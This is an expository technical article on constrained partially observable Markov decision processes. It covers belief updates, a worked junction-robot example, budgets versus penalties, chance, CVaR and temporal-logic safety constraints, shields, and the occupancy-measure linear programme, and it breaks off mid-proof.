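# Constrained POMDPs: safe sequential decisions under partial observability, and when their solution methods provably converge

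## What problem does a constrained POMDP pose?

A constrained partially observable Markov decision process (CPOMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions without seeing the true state of the world. The agent must collect as much reward as it can while keeping the expected total of one or more costs within limits. It might be a delivery robot, a crew that inspects an ageing bridge, or a radio that uses a channel when the channel's owner is not transmitting. Reward measures how well the agent does its job, and costs measure what the designer wants to limit, such as collisions or energy use. The limit on each cost's expected total is called its budget.

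The model combines two older extensions of the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent observes the full state and maximizes only reward. The partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds the hidden state, and the constrained MDP (CMDP) adds the budgets.

### Decisions with the state in view

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four parts: a finite set S of states of the world, a finite set A of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking that action in that state. At each step the agent sees the state, picks an action and receives the reward, and the world moves to its next state.

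"Markov" refers to the assumption, built into T and R, that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Given these, also knowing the earlier states would not improve predictions of the future.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same situation, and randomised if it sometimes picks at random. The usual way to compare policies over a long run is to add up the rewards after multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. This keeps the total finite even if the run never ends. Kaelbling and her co-authors note that this discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total when the run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, which is often the more natural interpretation. With γ = 0.95, the run lasts 20 steps on average, and a steady reward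 of 1 per step gives a discounted total of 20.

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Neither property is guaranteed once the state is hidden and budgets apply.

### Decisions with the state hidden

A POMDP adds to the MDP a finite set Ω of observations, which the agent receives instead of seeing the state itself. It also adds an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o after taking action a and landing in state s′.

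The standard illustration from Kaelbling and colleagues is a robot that finds its way around a large office building. Its wheels slip, so it sometimes overshoots a turn, and its sensors are unreliable, so a corridor can look like a corner. The robot needs memory to reach a particular office, because if it chose each action from its latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in every spot that looks alike.

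What it has to remember is, in principle, everything. The history at step t is the full sequence of observations and actions so far,

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

and the most general kind of policy maps each history to a probability distribution over actions. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, define policies in just this way. The trouble is the number of histories. With two actions and two observations there are already about two million of them at step 10, and each further step multiplies the count by four.

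A belief is a more compact memory. It is a probability distribution b over the hidden states, given the history, so that b(s) is the probability that the world is now in state s. The agent begins with an initial belief b₀ and revises it after every step by Bayes' theorem. If it held belief b, took action a and observed o, its new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a).

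The sum on the right applies the transition function to the old belief to give the probability of each new state before the observation comes in. The factor O(s′, a, o) then weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state. The denominator, P(o | b, a), is the total of these weighted probabilities over all s′, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with four cells in a row, where the third cell is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and an agent that runs into a wall stays put. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of cells 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east, the prediction step gives probabilities of about 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four cells. The agent then fails to observe the goal, which rules out cell 3. Dividing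 the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives a belief of 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without observing the goal, the belief in cell 4 rises to 0.736, so the agent has learned a good deal about its position from two identical observations.

The agent keeps a whole distribution over states, rather than just the most probable state, because what it should do depends on how unsure it is. A robot that believes it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor may do well to read a sign before going further. A POMDP needs no special category for such information-gathering actions, since their value comes from the observation function.

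The belief is also a sufficient statistic for the current state, meaning that if it is computed correctly, no further detail of the history would improve the agent's estimate of that state. This lets a planner treat the POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs, though there are now infinitely many of them. Whether the agent can still discard the rest of its history when it has to stay within a budget is a separate question.

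### Adding the budgets

A CPOMDP is a POMDP with K cost functions and K budgets. Written out in full it is the tuple

(S, A, Ω, T, O, R, C₁, …, C_K, d₁, …, d_K, γ, b₀),

where Cₖ(s, a) ≥ 0 is the cost of type k that the agent incurs by taking action a in state s, and dₖ is the budget for that type. The definition in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) is shorter still, a POMDP together with a cost function and a limit, both of which may be vectors. The problem is to find a policy π that solves

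maximise E_π [ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E_π [ Σₜ γᵗ Cₖ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dₖ for every k = 1, …, K,

with both sums running from t = 0 onwards. A policy that meets all K budgets is feasible. If no policy does, the problem has no solution, and the designer has to relax a budget or build a better robot. If at least one does, Zaccaria and colleagues prove for the case of a single cost that some history-dependent policy attains the maximum.

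With K = 0 this is an ordinary POMDP. If the observation always reveals the state, it is a CMDP.

The expectation E_π averages over every source of randomness: the starting state, the state transitions, the sensor errors and any random choices the policy makes. A single run may therefore go well over budget without violating the constraint, as long as other runs stay far enough under it. Some other kinds of safety requirements forbid this.

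A budget's size also means little without the discount factor γ. Zaccaria and colleagues scale costs to lie between 0 and 1, so the total discounted cost is at most 1/(1 − γ), and a larger budget would constrain nothing. With γ = 0.95, the maximum is 20, and a budget of 1 corresponds to a steady cost of 0.05 per step.

### Where the model came from

Budget constraints were first studied in MDPs, where the state is fully observed. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, takes as the starting point a chapter on "problems with constraints" in Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes. Eitan Altman's monograph *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) became the basic reference. Altman's results cover finite and countable state sets, but a POMDP treated as an MDP over beliefs has uncountably many states, so the results do not carry over directly. Piunovskiy and Mao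 (2000) addressed uncountable state spaces by adding a running figure for the expected constraint cost to the state and penalising any solution that exceeded the limit. They illustrated the method on a problem with an exact analytical solution.

Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008), in *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*, then gave an early numerical method for the partially observable case. The applications they had in mind included quickest change detection, in which an observer watches a noisy signal and must raise an alarm soon after its statistics change, subject to a cap on the probability of a false alarm. They also included structural maintenance, in which a maintainer decides when to inspect, repair or replace a structure whose fatigue damage tests reveal only imperfectly. Unlike the formulation above, theirs considers only deterministic policies and requires the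 budget to hold from every possible starting state, and both differences turned out to matter.

Later work mostly follows a version close to that of Kim, Lee and colleagues (2011). Their paper, *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs*, uses K costs, a single initial belief, and policies that may randomise. They remarked that the CPOMDP had received much less attention than the CMDP. Fifteen years later, Zaccaria and colleagues still describe the theoretical guarantees for learning in CPOMDPs as limited.

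### A robot at a junction

A small example shows most of what is peculiar about CPOMDPs. A robot arrives at a junction that is occupied with probability 0.3. Its sensor reads "clear" or "occupied" and is right 80% of the time in either case. After one reading the robot either crosses or stays, and the episode ends. Crossing earns a reward of 1, but also incurs a cost of 1 if the junction is occupied. Staying has zero reward and zero cost. The budget is d = 0.1.

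There is only one decision, so discounting has no effect. The cost is 1 if the robot drives into an occupied junction and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the probability that it does so. Crossing earns a reward of 1 even when the junction is occupied, because only the cost measures danger.

The reading arrives before any action, so the belief update needs no prediction step, only the weighting and the division. The sensor reads "clear" with probability

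0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62,

and the junction is in fact occupied in 0.06 of that 0.62. After "clear", then, the robot's belief that the junction is occupied is 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 0.097. The sensor reads "occupied" with the remaining probability,

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38,

which gives a belief of 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.632. Even after a warning, the junction is free more than a third of the time.

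With two readings and two actions, there are four deterministic policies. Each policy's reward is the probability that the robot crosses, and its cost is the probability that the robot crosses while the junction is occupied.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the budget of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cross | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Cross on "clear" | 0.62 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Cross on "occupied" | 0.38 | 0.24 | No |
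| Always cross | 1 | 0.30 | No |

The best deterministic policy within the budget is to cross when the sensor reads "clear", which earns a reward of 0.62. It uses only 0.06 of the 0.1 that the designer allowed, so a robot that may randomise can use the rest to earn more reward.

Let x be the probability that the robot crosses after "clear" and y the probability that it crosses after "occupied". The problem becomes

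maximise 0.62x + 0.38y subject to 0.06x + 0.24y ≤ 0.1, with x and y between 0 and 1.

Crossing after "clear" yields about 10.3 units of reward per unit of cost, and crossing after "occupied" only about 1.6. The robot should therefore always cross after "clear" (x = 1), which leaves 0.04 of the budget for crossing after "occupied". It can do that with probability y = 0.04 / 0.24 = 1/6. This optimal policy has an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and an expected reward of 0.62 + 0.38/6 ≈ 0.683.

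Without a sensor, the robot could do no better than cross one time in three, for a reward of 0.333 at the same cost of 0.1. A robot that saw the true state would cross whenever the junction was free, which earns 0.7 at no cost. It would then use the whole budget by also crossing one time in three when the junction was occupied, raising its reward to 0.8. The noisy sensor therefore recovers three quarters of the gap between these two rewards, but partial observability still lowers the robot's reward by about 0.117.

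Few designers would want the last of these policies. When the robot sees that the junction is occupied, it still drives in a third of the time, because there is budget left over. The policy is optimal because the constraint limits only an average, so maximising reward uses whatever budget remains. A designer who finds this unacceptable needs a smaller budget or a different kind of constraint.

### Why not just use a penalty?

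The older and simpler practice is to combine the reward and the cost into a single reward. The designer picks a weight c, subtracts c times the cost from the reward, and solves an ordinary POMDP. In reinforcement learning, this practice is backed by Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", the idea that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single signal.

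This practice works badly at the junction. With a penalty weight of 1, crossing is worthwhile even after a warning (1 − 0.632 is positive), so the robot always crosses and its expected cost is 0.30, three times the budget. With a weight of 2, the robot crosses only on "clear", and its expected cost is 0.06. Raising the weight from 2 to 10 changes nothing, and at 11 the robot stops crossing. At a single weight between 1 and 2, crossing and staying tie after "occupied". The policy that earns 0.683 is optimal at that weight, but so is the policy that always crosses, and a solver may return either. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that the same problem arises in any CMDP whose constrained optimum has to randomise. Even the right weight leaves a tie, and the tied policies may violate the constraint.

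Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a broader case against fixed penalties, with a focus on training neural networks. They show that in non-convex problems there may be no penalty coefficient for which the constrained optimum even ties for best. This result does not transfer to CPOMDPs when policies may randomise, because the trade-off curve between reward and cost is then concave, and the only difficulty left is the tie described above.

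Their other two arguments apply here unchanged, and are probably the ones that matter most to designers. First, constrained methods can save work. A penalty coefficient sets an exchange rate between the objective and the cost, so designers don't know what level of cost will result until training ends. In one of their experiments, a bisection search over coefficients took seven full training runs to produce a network with at least half of its parameters removed. A constrained method can do it in one. Second, a stated budget makes designers more accountable because it is a claim about the finished system that is either true or false. Anyone who raises the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 has visibly relaxed the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient can relax it just as much and look like routine tuning.

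Kim and colleagues had made a similar point from the perspective of the people who commission these systems. Experts in a field usually have their own measures and find the value function of a POMDP hard to interpret. Developers of spoken dialogue systems think in terms of the share of dialogues that succeed. A regulator that lets secondary radios share a licensed channel sets a maximum rate of collisions with the primary user. Such figures can go into a CPOMDP almost unchanged, whereas a penalty would have to be adjusted until the resulting policy produced the right figure.

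Ramirez and colleagues limit their case against penalties to requirements that are not negotiable, and accept that a penalty may suit a soft preference better. They also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve. A budget can also lead to a randomized policy, which, as Szepesvári points out, is difficult to defend to the people it affects. After a collision, the operator of the junction robot would have to explain that the robot had crossed because of a random number, even though its sensor had read "occupied". An operator who will not accept that can insist on a deterministic policy, which at this junction lowers the reward modestly, from 0.683 to 0.62.

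## Which safety requirements can the constraint express?

At the junction, a limit on expected cost is also a limit on the probability of a collision, because the robot decides once and a collision costs exactly 1. Over longer runs the two limits differ, and a designer may want a requirement other than either. Let F be the set of failure states and Z = Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) the total cost of a single run. Five common requirements are compared below.

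| Requirement | Formula | Something it permits | What would forbid that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected discounted cost | E[Z] ≤ d | Certain failure at step 50, if γ = 0.95 and d = 0.1 | A chance constraint |
| Limit on the probability of ever failing (chance constraint) | P(sₜ ∈ F for some t) ≤ Δ | Ten collisions in a bad run as readily as one | A limit on tail risk |
| Limit on tail risk | CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d | A slight scrape in every run | A chance constraint that counts a scrape as a failure |
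| Safety with probability one | P(sₜ ∉ F for all t) = 1 | Standing still for ever | A temporal-logic specification that includes finishing the job |
| Temporal-logic specification φ | P(the run satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − δ | A rare catastrophe, if δ > 0 | Safety with probability one |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst 1 − α share of runs. At the junction, the policy that earns 0.683 collides in one run in ten, so the worst tenth of its runs are all collisions and its CVaR at α = 0.9 is 1. The policy that crosses only on "clear" has a CVaR of 0.6.

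Only the requirement in the first row is already in CPOMDP form. Changing the states or the costs puts several of the others in that form, and the chance constraint is the simplest of these.

### From a failure probability to an expected cost

The conversion takes four steps.

1. Make failure absorbing. Once the world enters F, it stays there and earns no further reward.
2. Charge a cost of 1 on first entry to F and nothing at any other time. In the notation of the CPOMDP, C(s, a) is the sum of T(s, a, s′) over all s′ in F when s is outside F, and 0 when s is inside it.
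3. Drop the discount factor from the cost. The total cost of a run is now 1 if the run ever fails and 0 if it never does.
4. Take the expectation. The mean of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so the expected total cost equals the probability of ever failing, and the budget d is the risk limit Δ.

If the robot may start in F, the designer adds the probability that it does as a constant. If the run should continue after a failure, the designer can instead add a flag to the state that records whether a failure has happened, and apply the cost only when the flag first changes.

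Khonji, Jasour and Williams, in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, prove that chance-constrained problems reduce to CPOMDPs for runs of fixed length, so any CPOMDP algorithm also solves them. They also show that finding the best deterministic policy under an expectation or chance constraint is NP-hard with only two time steps, even when the agent sees the true state, whereas an ordinary POMDP with a fixed, short horizon is solvable in polynomial time. Choosing which risks to take within a limit resembles the knapsack problem of choosing which items to pack within a weight limit. For fully observed problems, McMahan, in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives a single polynomial-time approximation method that covers expectation, chance and probability-one constraints, provided the designer tolerates a small violation.

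### What discounting does to late failures

Most CPOMDP theory uses a discount factor below 1, so step 3 is easy to skip. With γ = 0.95, a failure at step 10 counts as 0.60 of a failure, one at step 50 as 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08, and one at step 100 as 0.006. A policy that is certain to destroy the robot at step 50 therefore stays within a budget of 0.1.

Discounting also understates the risk from a constant hazard. If a robot has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it fails within 100 steps with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, but its expected discounted cost is only about 0.17 with a discount factor of 0.95. If missions end at random, after 20 steps on average, discounting doesn't understate the risk, because 0.17 is then the true probability of failure.

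Otherwise the safest course is to leave the cost undiscounted, whether or not the reward is discounted. This works as long as every policy's runs have a bounded expected length. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) rules out discounting altogether on the grounds that risk matters throughout the plan. A designer whose solver requires discounting can shrink the budget instead. Any failure up to step N adds at least γᴺ to the discounted cost, so a discounted budget of γᴺΔ keeps the probability of failing by step N to at most Δ. With γ = 0.95, N = 50 and Δ = 0.1, the budget is 0.0077, which is safe but will usually make the robot far too conservative.

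### Execution risk

A planner that works with beliefs has to compute the probability of failure along a branching tree of observations. Adding up the risk at each step counts some runs twice, because a robot that has already crashed cannot crash again. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derive a recursion that avoids this. They define the execution risk er(b) as the probability of failing now or later, starting from belief b and following a given policy:

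er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) · Σₒ P(o | b̂, a) · er(b′ₒ).

Here r(b) is the probability, under b, that the agent is already in a failure state. The belief b̂ is b with the failure states removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, and a is the action the policy takes. For each observation o, b′ₒ is the usual Bayesian update of b̂. At the last step, er(b) equals r(b), so a planner can work backwards from there. The chance constraint is er(b₀) ≤ Δ.

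*Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Fixed-Horizon POMDPs with Durative Actions* (Khonji and Khalifa, 2023) gives an example in which a robot passes through two cells and has a 0.1 probability of slipping into a fire at each. The route's execution risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a limit of 0.2 permits the route but a limit of 0.1 does not.

The rescaled belief matters more when the hidden state persists. Suppose a parked van may occupy the junction, and the robot must cross and later come back. After reading "clear", the robot has a belief of 0.097 that the van is there. If it survives the first crossing, there is no van, so the return trip carries no risk. The recursion therefore gives a total risk of 0.097 + 0.903 × 0 = 0.097. A planner that did not condition on survival would add 0.097 for each crossing and get 0.194, twice the true risk.

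RAO\*, the search algorithm built on this recursion, grows a tree of beliefs from b₀. It estimates future reward optimistically, never overestimates future risk, and discards any branch whose risk already exceeds the limit. It requires the complete model: transition and observation probabilities, the initial belief and the set F.

Santana and colleagues describe the resulting finite-horizon policies as optimal and deterministic, but later work disputes the optimality. Khonji and Khalifa write that RAO\* policies may be arbitrarily far from optimal, and *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adds that the algorithm gives no bound on the gap. Khonji and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the original, note that RAO\* can also report that no solution exists when there is one. The shared risk limit is probably the cause. Ayton and Williams (2018) explain in *Vulcan*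 that, in fully observed problems, the best action in a state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy. A search that settles one branch at a time may therefore use up the allowed risk on the wrong branches.

Stopping the search early is more dangerous because the computed risk can be wrong. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example in which the interrupted algorithm assigns zero risk to an unexplored branch. It computes a risk of 1/4 for its chosen policy, which appears to satisfy the limit of 2/3. A completed search therefore supports the claim that the policy respects Δ, assuming the model is right, but I would not rely on the claim that the policy is optimal.

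### Risk concentrated in a few runs

The most common objection to budgets on expected cost is that they don't constrain how the cost is distributed across runs. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) point out in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that an optimal policy may meet such a budget by mixing rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent excessive caution.

The junction robot can do this. Suppose it meets ten independent junctions in a shift, carries on after any collision, and has a budget of one expected collision per shift, with no discounting. At every junction, it can follow the optimal rule found earlier, which is to always cross on "clear" and to cross on "occupied" with probability 1/6. Or it can use a mixture policy, which draws one of several policies at the start and follows it throughout. With probability 5/6 it crosses only on "clear" for the whole shift, and with probability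 1/6 it crosses at every junction. Both approaches have an expected reward of 6.83.

| | Random choice at each junction | Random choice once per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of collisions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probability of at least one collision | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Average number of collisions in the worst tenth of shifts | 2.85 | 3.95 |

The budget on expected cost does not distinguish between the two policies, and the other constraints rank them in opposite orders. A chance constraint with Δ = 0.6 permits only the mixture policy, because it concentrates its collisions in fewer shifts. That concentration also makes the mixture's worst shifts worse, so a CVaR limit of 3 permits only the policy that randomises at each junction. Both constraints are more risk-averse than expected cost, but they penalise different risks. The designer therefore has to decide whether one shift with four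 collisions is worse than four shifts with one collision each.

There are two replies to the objection. If a run costs 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise, as in the conversion above, the expected cost is the failure probability, which determines the whole cost distribution. If costs vary in size, the designer can change what the constraint measures. Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit the expected excess, E[max(Z − w, 0)], which counts only the part of a run's total cost Z above a threshold w. This is still an expected cost if the state includes the total cost so far, because the excess can then be assigned as a cost at the end of the run.

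Tail risk fits the same pattern, since

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + E[max(Z − w, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

Choosing some w below d and limiting the expected excess over w to (1 − α)(d − w) guarantees a CVaR of at most d. In the shift example with α = 0.9, d = 3 and w = 2, the limit is 0.1 collisions. Randomising at each junction meets this limit with an expected excess of 0.085, while the mixture policy exceeds it at 0.214.

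On a simulated driving task, the version of Moghimi and Ávila Pires' algorithm with an ordinary budget kept its average cost just under the limit, but individual runs often exceeded it and some cost more than twice as much. The version with the excess constraint reduced the expected excess almost to zero, with a fairly small loss of reward. The agents in these experiments observe the full state. If the costs are hidden, their running total becomes part of the hidden state, and the belief has to cover it too. Even estimating the tail risk of a fixed policy takes a lot of computation in a POMDP. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* speeds this up by using a simplified model to bound the CVaR, so that a planner can discard clearly inferior actions early.

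Neither reply changes how risk is distributed across the robot's observations. At a single junction, an overall limit of 0.1 still lets the robot sometimes cross after reading "occupied", when the probability of a collision is 0.632. A limit of 0.1 applied after every reading would forbid this but still allow crossing after "clear", when the probability is 0.097. Constraints imposed at every later belief matter most to agents that re-plan as they go, such as those using online search with probabilistic constraints, as in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024).

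### Safety with probability one

Some designers will accept no risk of failure, which simplifies the problem in one respect. Whether a policy can avoid F with probability one depends only on which states have positive probability under the belief (the belief's support), not on how large those probabilities are. A problem with n states has infinitely many beliefs but at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, so an algorithm can in principle check every support.

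A shield uses this kind of knowledge to protect an agent while it learns. Before each action, it removes the options that could leave the agent unable to guarantee its safety, and the agent chooses among the rest. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) combined shields with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and error, and tested the combination in environments where rewards are rare. The shields kept the agents safe during learning. They could also speed up learning and improve the final policy, presumably because an agent that avoids fatal mistakes has more time to find the reward.

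A shield needs a model of which transitions and observations are possible, but it doesn't need their exact probabilities or the reward function. Its safety guarantee fails if the model omits a transition that can happen. In experiments, Carr and colleagues also found that agents stayed safe after the shield was switched off at the end of an initial learning phase. Switching it off helps if the shield is too conservative, but safety is then no longer guaranteed.

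At the junction, a shield would never let the robot cross, because the sensor is wrong 20% of the time and both states remain possible after either reading. The reward therefore falls from 0.62 to 0. Even a sensor that wrongly read "clear" only once in a million times would not help, since the robot could cross only if "clear" completely ruled out an occupied junction. For most physical robots, sensor noise has no hard limits, so safety with probability one is useful only in a model that leaves out very unlikely events. Much of the risk then depends on which events the model leaves out.

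An equally strict requirement can apply to a run's total payoff instead of to particular states. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* maximises the expected payoff while requiring every run's payoff to meet a threshold, so high payoffs on some runs cannot offset a payoff below the threshold on another.

### Tasks that unfold over time

Linear temporal logic can express requirements that a set of forbidden states cannot, such as "inspect the boiler, and never enter the hazardous area on the way". Its formulas combine statements about the current state using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues, 2023) shows how to turn such a formula into a CPOMDP when runs are finite.

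They first translate the formula into a finite automaton, a machine that reads the run step by step and ends in an accepting state exactly when the run satisfies the formula. For the boiler task, three automaton states are enough: not yet inspected, inspected, and violated. The designer adds the automaton's state to the state of the world and gives a score of 1 at the end of any run that finishes in "inspected". By the same argument as in the four-step conversion, the expected score is the probability that the run satisfies the formula, and the constraint requires it to be at least 1 − δ. Since the robot may not know whether it has strayed into the hazardous area, its belief must cover pairs of world state and automaton state. Given a full model, Kalagarla and colleagues' planner, which is based on no-regret learning, guarantees near-optimal reward and approximate satisfaction of the constraint.

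Requirements such as "keep returning to the charging station for ever" involve infinite runs, which are much harder to handle. No algorithm can decide in general whether some policy satisfies such a requirement with probability above zero. Satisfaction with probability one is still decidable, again because it depends only on the support, and *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) uses this to build a lower bound.

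The method looks for winning supports. A set of states is a winning support if a single policy satisfies the formula with probability one from every state in the set. If the current belief puts probability 0.8 on such a set, the agent can switch to that policy and succeed with probability at least 0.8. The planner searches for actions that maximize this lower bound. It cannot add up the probabilities of all states from which success is possible, because two of them may require different actions and the agent cannot tell which one it is in.

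Ignoring this last point can produce a policy that never satisfies the formula. In a small test problem, an earlier method that scores each state as if the agent could see it reported a success probability of 1, but its policy satisfied the formula with probability 0. The method of Zhou and colleagues certified 0.8. On standard benchmarks, it handled models with up to 43,200 states, counting the automaton, and took about three minutes for each of its two stages. When the task was to reach a goal while avoiding traps, however, the satisfaction probability was only 0.334 on a 50 × 50 grid and 0.000 on a 120 × 120 grid. These low values may reflect a hard task, a loose bound or too short a search. The method also needs accurate probabilities to compute a figure like 0.8 from supports, and it maximises only the chance of satisfying the formula, with no separate reward to trade against it.

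### Reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard

One temporal task is common enough in robotics to have its own methods. In a reach-avoid problem, the robot must get to a goal set G and stay out of an unsafe set F. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, state it in continuous time as

P(xₜ ∈ G) ≥ 1 − δ_g for some time t, and P(xₜ ∉ F for all t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ_a.

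Because "for all t" is inside the probability, the guarantee covers the whole mission. Earlier safety filters of this type guaranteed only that the robot was safe with high probability at each moment separately, so the chance of staying safe throughout could shrink towards zero as the mission got longer.

Their filter represents the belief by a large number of sampled states, or particles. It changes the robot's intended control as little as possible, subject to keeping all but a small share of the particles out of F. If it limits the risk to ε between one measurement and the next, then over M such intervals the robot stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴹ. With ε = 0.01 and M = 50 that is only 0.605. To reach 0.99 over the whole mission, the designer must set ε = 1 − 0.99^(1/50) ≈ 0.0002, and the statistical method behind the filter then needs about 5,000 particles. (The formula printed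 in the paper, 1 − δ_a^(1/M), would give ε ≈ 0.088 and a guarantee of just 1%, so it looks like a slip.)

The guarantee requires a model of the robot's motion and sensors. It also assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, which holds only approximately for any finite number of particles, and that the filter can always find a permissible control. A new measurement must also never turn a belief that was safe enough into one that is not, and Vahs and colleagues report that this never happened in their simulations or experiments. A controller that seeks out informative measurements provides a separate guarantee of progress towards the goal. Safety and progress can conflict, for example when the best place to take a measurement is next to the hazard, and the robot may then get stuck. The proposed remedy is to try a different information-gathering move, which worked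 in a test but comes without a proof.

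## Can a policy act on the belief alone?

In an ordinary POMDP, an optimal policy needs only the current belief if the horizon is finite, and the same holds for a large class of discounted problems. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) gives this as a standard result. The usual proof works backwards, from the best action at later beliefs to the best action now. That proof fails when there is a budget, because the budget applies jointly to beliefs that the agent reaches on different runs. The best action at one belief then depends on how much cost the policy incurs at the others.

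The conclusion still holds for a CPOMDP if the agent may randomise, the reward and the costs share a discount factor, and the designer computes the policy for one known initial belief. The proof is based on how often a policy visits each belief.

### Replacing the hidden state

The agent always knows its own history, so a CPOMDP becomes a CMDP if whole histories serve as the states. Zaccaria and colleagues spell out the construction. When the agent has history h and takes action a, its next history is h with a and the next observation o added at the end. Only o is random, and its probability is

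P(o | h, a) = Σₛ Σₛ′ b_h(s) T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o),

where b_h is the belief that h produces. The reward and costs become averages over the same belief:

R(h, a) = Σₛ b_h(s) R(s, a) and Cₖ(h, a) = Σₛ b_h(s) Cₖ(s, a).

Every policy has the same expected reward and costs in this CMDP as in the original problem. Observations have the same probabilities in both, so the policy produces the same distribution over histories. The policy chooses its action from the history alone, so the action gives no further information about the hidden state. The average of R(sₜ, aₜ) over all runs with history hₜ and action aₜ is therefore R(hₜ, aₜ). Weighting by γᵗ and summing over t gives the same expected total reward in both problems, and the same argument applies to each cost.

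This CMDP is no easier to solve, because a history never repeats. But h enters the formulas above only through b_h. Two histories with the same belief offer the same expected reward and costs for each action, and lead to the same next beliefs with the same probabilities. Merging them gives a CMDP whose states are beliefs, which Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, define with the transition rule

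P(b′ | b, a) = Σ P(o | b, a), summed over every o that turns b into b′.

An agent with a fixed initial belief and finitely many actions and observations can reach only countably many beliefs, so results for CMDPs with countably many states apply even though the set of all possible beliefs is uncountable.

Merging histories that share a belief prevents a policy from acting differently after each of them. We still have to show that acting differently would give no advantage.

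### Counting visits

The occupancy measure of a policy π records the discounted number of times that the agent is expected to hold belief b and take action a:

y(b, a) = E_π [ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(bₜ = b, aₜ = a) ],

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Over all pairs, y adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.95. (Some authors multiply by 1 − γ to get a probability distribution.) Each visit to a pair contributes that pair's expected reward, so the policy's total reward is Σ y(b, a) R(b, a), and its costs have the same form. Reward and costs are thus linear in y, although they are not linear in the policy's action probabilities.

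The numbers y(b, a) cannot be chosen freely, because every visit to a belief is either the start of a run or the result of an earlier visit somewhere. This gives the flow constraint:

Σₐ y(b′, a) = ρ(b′) + γ Σ_b Σₐ y(b, a) P(b′ | b, a) for every b′.

Here ρ(b′) is the probability that the agent holds belief b′ when it first acts. In the version of Poupart and colleagues the agent acts before it observes anything, so ρ is 1 at b₀ and 0 elsewhere. The CPOMDP is now a linear programme:

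maximise Σ y(b, a) R(b, a)

subject to the flow constraint, Σ y(b, a) Cₖ(b, a) ≤ dₖ for every k, and y(b, a) ≥ 0.

Dividing each y(b, a) in a solution by the total number of visits to b recovers a policy, σ(a | b) = y(b, a) / Σₐ′ y(b, a′).

At the junction, the reading comes before the action, so ρ is 0.62 at the belief 0.097 and 0.38 at the belief 0.632. There are no later steps, so the flow constraint only requires the y values for crossing and staying to add up to ρ at each belief. The optimal policy found earlier has y = 0.62 for crossing after "clear" and y = 0.38/6 ≈ 0.063 for crossing after "occupied".

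A computer can solve this programme exactly if the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs. Poupart and colleagues note that the number of reachable beliefs is often infinite or too large to enumerate. In those cases, planners approximate the programme with a sample of beliefs.

### Why the rest of the history adds nothing

For any policy π, however it uses its history, the following steps build a policy σ that depends only on the belief and has the same expected reward and costs.

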